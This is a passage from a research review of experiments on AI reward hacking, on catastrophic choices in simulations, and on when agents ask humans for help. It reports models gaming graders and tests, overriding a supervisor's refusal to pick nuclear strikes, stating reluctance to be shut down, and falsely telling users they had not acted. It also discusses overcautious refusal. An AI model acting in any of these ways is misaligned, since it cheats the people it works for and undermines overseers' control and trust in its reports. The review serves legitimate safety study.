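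## Experiments on whether more compute produces more aggressive behaviour

The agents in these proofs follow rules their designers wrote, so extra compute can't make them bolder. Most real agents get their policies from training against a score, and researchers have tested how such agents change as they gain compute or capability. The tests mostly measure *reward hacking*, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended job. Reward hacking overlaps only partly with an aggressive policy. For example, an agent that copies the answers to a coding test takes the highest-scoring action without asking, but it doesn't destroy anything.

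### Larger networks with a flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. Each agent learned from a slightly wrong proxy reward, and the researchers then measured the agent's performance on the true reward. They tried nine proxies and made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the setting.

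In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short commutes, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The motorway traffic then moved faster, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car's passengers never arrived.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those cases it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a quite different policy, and tests on smaller agents would have given little warning. The true reward did not fall with network size for the remaining four proxies. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and usually earned more of the true reward, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane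 at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also tried longer training, finer control of the cars and more accurate information about infections. Each change lowered the true reward in the setting where they tested it, although more accurate information lowered it only slightly.

This is close to a proper test of claim A, because the researchers varied compute directly and didn't tell the agents to misbehave. But a lower true reward doesn't always mean a bolder policy. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use low but ignored the political consequences. The agents also couldn't ask anyone, and they were trained from scratch with no information about people, such as the fact that passengers mind being stranded. A language model would have that information. The experiment therefore tests the effect of stronger search separately from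 the other effects of compute.

### How far a model can optimise against a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a scoring model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate its ratings, then optimised a language model to score well on a small one and used the large one to rate the results.

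The large scorer's rating, which counts here as the true score, first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for this curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the true score relative to the start is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

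where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small scorer. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Suppose it peaks at 1,000 attempts, where $d$ is about 2.4. The formula then puts the return to the starting level at about 50 billion attempts, so extra attempts do harm very slowly.

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

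Here the true score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues found that this distance, $d$, grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If both patterns hold, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700. Longer training can therefore take a developer past the peak much sooner than sampling more answers can.

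Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to results from up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly forecast the results for up to 60,000. The amount of over-optimisation depended on which part of the system they enlarged. Larger proxy scorers, and proxy scorers trained on more comparisons, gave better true scores. But when the researchers replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and true scores barely changed. The larger model did not exploit the scorer more than the smaller one, which is evidence against the simplest form of claim A.

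Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference data without a separate scorer. Smaller models were worse in one respect, relying more heavily on simple features such as answer length. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula includes the amount of preference data used to train the scorer and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

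Gao's results with larger scorers fit the earlier theoretical point that compute used for better judging can offset the harm from stronger search. The worst outcome in all three studies was a bad answer, so none directly measures catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic choices in simulations

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as agents in charge of a country at war or a biology laboratory. Each agent chose from a short list of actions, one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. Another language model described the result of each action, and the researchers arranged for about three-quarters of the results to be bad. The agent could ask a supervisor for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the supervisor always refused.

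Each model played four scenarios 100 times each, and another 9,600 runs tested whether agents lied about their actions. Most models chose the catastrophic action, at rates between 13% and 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always refused to act in the war scenarios.

Among the eight conventional models, those that scored higher on a reasoning test made catastrophic choices less often. This trend did not hold for the four models trained to reason at length before answering, which had the highest reasoning scores but abnormally high rates of catastrophic choices. Models that reasoned better were more likely to go ahead after the supervisor had refused.

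This result partly supports claim A, but Xu and colleagues compared finished models from several developers and did not vary compute. The break in the trend could come from the reinforcement learning used to train the reasoning models or from some other difference in their training. Nobody instructed the agents to cause a catastrophe, but the scenarios put heavy pressure on them. The agents made catastrophic choices more often when they received more bad news or when the scenario described the catastrophic action as more effective, and less often when the consequences were more severe.

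When the researchers told GPT-4o that it must get permission first, it took the catastrophic action far less often, at most ten times in 1,000 runs of a scenario. Giving the agent an option to abandon the task also helped, though it still often took the catastrophic action. GPT-4o is a conventional model, so this doesn't show that the reasoning models would obey the permission rule.

Xu and colleagues accept that their conclusions may not apply directly to real deployments. A model that picks a nuclear strike from a menu may be responding as if the exercise were a game, and a real agent would also need access to the weapons. The experiment is better evidence that models sometimes override a refusal than of how often they would do so when the stakes are real.

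### Does greater capability make models harder to control?

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each model received 76 scenarios designed to elicit attempts to avoid shutdown, copy itself or deceive people. A short addition to each prompt either encouraged or forbade such behaviour, and another model judged the replies.

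| Model | Size | Bad replies when encouraged | Bad replies when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4B | 66% | 24% |
| Base | 30B | 60% | 25% |
| Instruct | 4B | 72% | 4.2% |
| Instruct | 30B | 82% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 4B | 82% | 9.9% |
| Thinking | 30B | 73% | 4.2% |

The base models were not trained to follow instructions. Among the models that were, the larger ones misbehaved less when told not to, but the differences are small. For example, the two Instruct figures correspond to three and two bad replies out of 71. Hoscilowicz treats differences of a few points as no clear shift.

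Model size within one family is a reasonable stand-in for training compute, so this comparison isolates the effect of compute better than one between unrelated models. But the prompts directly asked for or prohibited the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show what the models do when the prompt doesn't mention it. It also tested single written replies, and an agent might describe a safe plan and then act differently over a long job. Still, forbidding the behaviour worked about as well at both sizes, which is some evidence against the view that larger models become harder to restrain.

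### Longer reasoning

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the inference compute of trained models. They gave models different reasoning budgets, and also let them reason freely and compared the shorter attempts at each question with the longer ones.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" looked for tasks where longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, a simple question about counting two objects also contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy improved with a larger reasoning budget in a version with irrelevant computer code. On standard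 arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not make any of the models less accurate.

The finding closest to claim A is that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be shut down when it reasoned for longer about questions on self-preservation. Other models showed different patterns. Sonnet 4 was answering direct questions about the subject, and it stated a preference rather than trying to avoid shutdown. The distraction results may matter more for an agent clearing disk space, because extra reasoning could give an irrelevant detail, such as the word "temporary" in a folder name, more influence over its decision.

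Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. Suppose an agent tries the same clean-up thirty times. If it deletes the backup folder every time, its error is *bias*. If it makes a different mistake each time, its error is mostly *variance*. The two add up:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of total error that comes from variance. If Claim A is true, errors should come mainly from bias, because an aggressive agent should keep finding the same high-scoring action. But an erratic agent that deletes a company's only backup once in thirty attempts is also dangerous, because the company can't undo the deletion.

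The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding jobs and questions about AI safety. Failures were more erratic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. But when the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, rather than the cause of its erratic answers.

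As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their incoherence (the share of their error due to variance) fell on easy questions and, less clearly, rose on the hardest ones. Higher incoherence doesn't necessarily mean more erratic behaviour. If a model's error falls from 40 to 10 and its variance from 10 to 5, its incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% even though its variance halves.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen objectives, where they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate as models improve. Their experiments didn't test this case, because the tasks had clear right answers and a model could not gain by exploiting the score. Their results are therefore compatible with Pan's, and offer little reassurance to a developer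 who can't define a good score for a job.

### Reinforcement learning and successive models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks such as searching logs and training a small classifier, which the models could solve honestly or through shortcuts. In one case, o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it listed the files in its workspace, found the grader's index and copied the answers in two steps. The instructions didn't mention cheating.

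The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 used forbidden shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

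| Model | Jobs completed | Shortcuts on standard jobs | Shortcuts on harder jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed about as many jobs as o3 without taking any shortcuts on the standard versions, so high capability on these tasks didn't require reward hacking. Thaman also closed many of the shortcuts by restricting file access and checking the work more strictly. Across all models, the rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed barely changed.

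*ImpossibleBench* (2025) used a harsher test, in which the unit tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated 54% of the time on one set of tasks. But the more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. These rates measure cheating when no honest solution can pass, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

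Luo, Luu and colleagues compared successive models from the same developer in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026). They examined 3,810 successful attempts at tests of agents' abilities for clear evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix real software, many agents found the official solution in the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which the agent cheated in at least one attempt.

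| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The first step in each row looks like strong support for claim A, and the second goes sharply against it. Part of the fall for Anthropic's models occurs because a model that stops cheating fails some tasks, and failed tasks aren't counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the figure still falls from 67% to 11%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the models did not all have the same access to the stored history and the internet. This is an equally good reason to be cautious about interpreting the earlier rise.

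Fable 5.1 did not improve on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where its rate was 3.0% against 1.5% for Fable 5, a difference of about one task. Results from a single test can therefore mislead. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models had resolved the reward hacking seen in earlier ones. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 73% that Luo and colleagues found for Fable 5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured cheating in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from rates like these.

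Reading a stored solution is also less serious than deleting a customer's records. A developer could train a model not to read stored solutions, and the model could still be careless with files. The cheating rates are evidence of how readily agents exploit a score, but only weak evidence of how they treat irreversible actions.

### More agents on the same job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

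The test data included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating 27 of these and discharging everyone else costs an average of $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice. Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

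A second task gave the opposite result to the first, which had suggested that the problem grows with capability. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

The failures in the sepsis task came largely from diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams tested the whole system less often, and agents that noticed a problem were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the safety gap, though the same explanation worked less well for the recommender. The agents were following narrow instructions rather than pursuing a bold plan, and nobody was responsible for the outcome.

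Mutual reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to roughly the level of single agents, or better. The experiment changed both the number of agents and how they divided the work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

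*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated the effect of the number of agents from the effect of what they could see. Its 17 experiments gave about 20,000 agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work.

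Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When the team instructions left it out, 4 of 68 agents cheated. Team size alone had little effect, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 when they had no earlier work to look at.

Seeing a cheat had a far larger effect. Once an agent saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when it saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still copied the idea. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

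Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The models that cheated were disobeying explicit instructions, but Vaid had made honest success impossible and planted the first cheat in most experiments. His results suggest that adding agents is dangerous mainly when they learn from each other's accepted work. A large team could then spread one agent's bad idea quickly, even if each agent would behave well alone.

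### How predictable the trend is

A trend is predictable if someone can forecast the next result from the earlier ones. Gao and colleagues did this successfully for repeated attempts against a fixed scorer, but the same method fails for successive language models. Extending the rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 would have led to a forecast that Fable 5.1 would cheat on more than 73% of tasks, but it cheated on 11%. Forecasts for Pan's agents would have been wrong in the other direction, because the smaller agents gave little sign of the sudden shifts in the larger ones.

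"Predictably" is therefore justified for a narrow version of claim A, that if a developer keeps optimising against a fixed and flawed score, the results will probably get worse eventually. It isn't justified for compute in general, because developers also use compute to improve the score, and the experiments that varied model size or reasoning length found effects in both directions. Differences in training and the working environment seem to matter more than the amount of compute.

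The claim about catastrophic failures has even weaker support. Xu and colleagues tested agents that could take an irreversible action and could also ask someone, but they compared different models instead of varying compute. The studies that varied compute measured bad scores, wrong answers or stated preferences.

Task difficulty may predict cheating better than compute does. All 13 models in Thaman's study took more shortcuts on the harder versions of his tasks, including the models that took none on the standard versions. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to cheat on harder tasks. People give more capable agents harder work, so the rate of cheating in practice could rise even if each new model cheats less than the last on the same task.

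## Experiments on whether agents know when to ask, and what asking costs

Most of the agents in the compute experiments had nobody to ask, and the supervisor in Xu and colleagues' simulations refused every request. Those experiments therefore can't show whether an agent recognises the decisions it should hand to a person. An agent can make the mistake of continuing when it should stop, or of stopping when it should continue. If a test counts only the first mistake, an agent can pass it by refusing all work.

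### Acting and abstaining

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave agents tasks in pairs to count both failures to abstain and unnecessary abstentions. One task in each pair has complete instructions, and the agent should do it. The other is the same task with one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. The agent should then abstain, by refusing or asking for clarification, before it takes the action that matters. In one task, a user wants to cancel a flight and book another, but her rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction.

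The benchmark has 263 pairs set in 42 simulated work environments. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly. Acting is right in the first half of each pair and wrong in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses has a *paired accuracy* of zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability $p$ gets both halves right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

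The 17 language models in the study had paired accuracies between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with an average of 45.7%. On average, they acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and abstained correctly in 59.1% of the cases where they should have abstained. Models with opposite tendencies can reach nearly the same paired accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, with a paired accuracy of 59.4%, acted correctly 76.5% of the time and abstained correctly 79.0% of the time. It was the only model that was better at abstaining than at acting.

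Liu and colleagues found no sign that models were better at noticing a problem with a job when they understood the job well enough to do it. Within each model, they measured the correlation between success on the two halves of the same pair. It averaged −0.10, where 0 means no link, and was negative for 15 of the 17 models. If the two skills were unrelated, average paired accuracy would be about $0.806 \times 0.591$, or 48%, slightly above the actual figure.

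These correlations compare tasks within a single model, so they don't show what happens as models become more capable. A comparison of earlier and later models from the same developer comes closer to showing this. The last column of the table covers only pairs where the model did the job correctly, and gives the share where it also abstained correctly.

| Developer | Models compared | Paired accuracy | Abstained correctly, if it could do the job |
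|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 49.7% → 59.4% | 61.8% → 77.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.7% → 59.5% | 43.4% → 65.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 49.6% → 52.5% | 66.5% → 59.8% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 → V4 Pro | 41.4% → 36.9% | 50.2% → 42.3% |

The last column rose by 16 points for Anthropic and 22 for Google, but fell by 7 for OpenAI and 8 for DeepSeek. It would have fallen in every row if scale made agents reckless, and risen in every row if scale fixed the problem, so the results count against both views. They suggest that how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable the models are.

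The comparison doesn't isolate compute. Haiku and Flash are their developers' smaller models, so the first two rows mix size with age. Results for OpenAI's models also rose and fell between releases, with GPT-5.1 at 53.2% and GPT-5.4 at 64.0% in the last column. All 17 models are older than the Fable and GPT-6 models whose cheating rates changed abruptly, so 59.5% may no longer be the best score.

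In the off-switch calculations, a larger possible loss usually strengthened the case for asking rather than acting. But the models abstained correctly at similar rates on jobs that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5%), and on jobs that only called for a report (61.8%). In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of failures came after it had appeared in a tool's output. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

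In 2.6% of the cases where they should have abstained, agents went ahead and then told the user they had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the jobs that changed something. A company that relied on its agents' own reports to judge their caution would miss these cases.

### How much capability asking preserves

Nobody answers the agent's questions in AgentAbstain, so the benchmark can't measure how much an answer would have helped. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent use the answer and continue. They created three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One database question mentions "quick pit stops" without specifying how quick. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the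 missing detail if the question targets it and otherwise replies only that the question is irrelevant.

Each model had three attempts at a task and passed if any attempt succeeded. The researchers compared three conditions: the agent had all the missing details from the start, it could ask for them, or it could not ask. Models almost always failed in the last condition because the researchers kept only tasks with a pass rate of 5% or less.

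| Model | Type of task | Passed with all details | Passed when free to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
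| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept 43% of its full-information performance on database tasks and 14% on software tasks. An agent that asked about every missing piece of information early enough would keep nearly all of it by asking about four questions per task. Opus already asked more than four per task on average, but many of its questions didn't address the missing information. Its weakness was choosing what to ask, so asking more often alone wouldn't have fixed it.

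The pass rates are so low partly because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent that notices each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, notices all four only about 14% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues summarise the quality of an agent's questions in a score called *Ask-F1*. If $P$ is the share of questions that are on target and $R$ is the share of gaps the agent asks about,

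$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is low if either share is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has an $R$ of 80% but a $P$ of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The highest score in the table's six rows is Opus's 57.5% on database tasks. Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, however much harm a wrong guess would do.

The researchers also sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause and found a typical pattern for each developer's models:

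- OpenAI's models formed a wrong belief and acted on it confidently. They asked fewer than two questions per task and rarely noticed that anything was missing.
- Claude often noticed that something was wrong but didn't resolve it. In 9 of the 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong objective, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.
- Gemini asked broad questions that missed the gap, averaging 6.6 per database task.

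When free to ask, GPT-5.5 passed 32% of software tasks, while GPT-5.4 passed 1%. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27%. Such a large improvement between neighbouring versions suggests that the low scores reflect how developers trained these models rather than a lasting limit on what agents can do.

HiL-Bench gives claim B qualified support. Asking didn't lower capability on these tasks, because agents that didn't ask almost always failed. But the selection of tasks guaranteed this, so the benchmark can't show how much frequent questions would hurt performance on tasks that an agent can finish alone. AgentAbstain includes such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that abstained most reliably in the examples above, acted correctly on 76.5% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 91.7%. The two models differ in too many ways for the 15-point gap to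 measure the effect of caution.

### When an answer is still useful

An agent has to do some work before it knows what to ask, and by then it may have done too much work in the wrong direction. To test whether an agent could ask all its questions before it starts, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks but no access to the databases. It asked about only 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

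Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful. They removed one kind of information from a task, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it partway through as a message from the user. They timed the message as a percentage of the steps the agent normally took with full instructions. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts at fixing real software.

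| What was missing | Told at the start | Told after 10% | Told after 50% | Told after 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| A rule or limit | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| The source of the data | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In these coding tasks, even a very late answer was better than none. This contradicts the paper's general conclusion that agents do worse with an answer after the halfway point than with no answer. The figures are noisy, since each comes from only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model. For example, one row shows a 17-point advantage for getting an answer after 10% of the job rather than having the same information at the start, which is unlikely to reflect a real benefit.

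On a set of shorter tasks that used online tools, information about the goal lost its value much faster. The success rate was 78% if the agent learned the goal after 10% of the job, 50% after 30%, and 39% after 70%, which was about the same as if it never learned the goal. Getting information about the data source late was worse than never getting it, with success rates of 25% and 33% respectively.

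Gulati and colleagues explain the differences by how much of the agent's work depends on the missing information. If $C(t)$ is the share of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on it, the value of an answer at that time is at most

$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

where VOI stands for *value of information*. The formula treats those actions as impossible to undo, which is too pessimistic for coding, since an agent can rewrite a file. For an irreversible step such as deleting the backups, what matters is whether the question comes first, not how much of the job is done. A sensible agent would therefore explore without changing anything and then ask.

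The agents in the study timed their questions poorly. In 300 sessions of simulated office work where they were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3 sessions out of 100, compared with Claude's 11. These tasks were hard even with full instructions, so the results are weak evidence of whether Claude's questions were better.

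OpenAI's model asked most often here, but its successors asked least often in HiL-Bench. How often an agent asks can apparently change a lot with its version and the setting, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of work will hold on another.

### Training agents to ask

If poor questions come from training, better training should improve them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned up to 1 point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had asked about.

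This reward favors asking questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new gap earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end. A question with probability $p$ of finding one is therefore worth asking if $0.55p$ exceeds $0.1(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 15%. A larger penalty for irrelevant questions would raise that threshold, so the developer largely decides how readily the agent asks.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more of the gaps, wasted fewer questions and completed more of the 30 tasks kept for testing. Training only on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing missing information. HiL-Bench and Overman and Bayati's experiment both show that training can produce selective asking, but in HiL-Bench the agent has to discover the gaps as it works.

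Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model with only 1.7 billion parameters to ask questions on another agent's behalf. Their reward measures how much an answer helps the small model predict what the user wants. If $x$ is the job so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G$ the user's true goal, written in $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), the reward is

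$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

If the model doesn't ask, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. The reward is positive when a question is useful and negative when its answer only distracts the model. Early in training the average reward reached about 0.15, so a typical exchange made each token of the true goal about 16% more probable.

They tested the small model with five different agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. Total steps grew by only 0.3, or about 1%, because better information saved the agents work elsewhere. Most of the gain came from the 50 airline tasks, even though the small model had trained only on shop tasks.

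An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked more than twice as many questions in the same role and slightly lowered the average success rate, to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, the success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. Extra questions can evidently lower the success rate even when the user patiently answers them all, perhaps because irrelevant answers distract the agent.

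These gains are modest, and most of the agents still failed most of their tasks. The researchers also tested one agent with the user's full wishes given from the start. It succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18% with full instructions. Asking questions therefore gave nearly all the benefit of full instructions, but the agent failed 82% of the time even with those, so vague instructions accounted for only a small part of its failures.

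### Weighing a question against its cost

An agent can also calculate whether each question is worth asking, without any extra training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the reasoning of the off-switch game into a general procedure. The agent lists what the user might want, estimates the probability of each possibility and finds the best action given those estimates. It then imagines each possible answer to a question, revises the probabilities and works out how much better its action would be. If $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ are the agent's beliefs after answer $y$, the question is worth

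$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. For the backup folder, the formula gives a perfect answer a value of 5 points, the same as calculated earlier.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence is high enough. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of animal-guessing and medical diagnosis tasks, where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess. For each cost of asking, they tried many settings of the simpler rules and picked the best, which makes the comparison demanding.

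| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The rule does well when the penalty for asking is low but poorly when it is high. At the highest penalty, it does worse than never asking. This shouldn't happen to an agent with accurate probabilities, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from asking. Its stated probabilities were in fact less accurate for medical diagnosis, where the most was at stake.

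*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from a poor decision about whether to hand work over has a limit that depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own chance of success. Improving that estimate matters more than refining the rule for when to hand work over, and the most damage occurs when the agent is confident and wrong.

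Agents can also be unsure for different reasons. On the server, an agent might be unsure which of fifty caches to clear first, and the administrator couldn't help much with that. It might also not know whether she wants to keep last year's backups, which only she can settle. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent give separate figures for its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request, and ask only when its doubt about the request passes a threshold.

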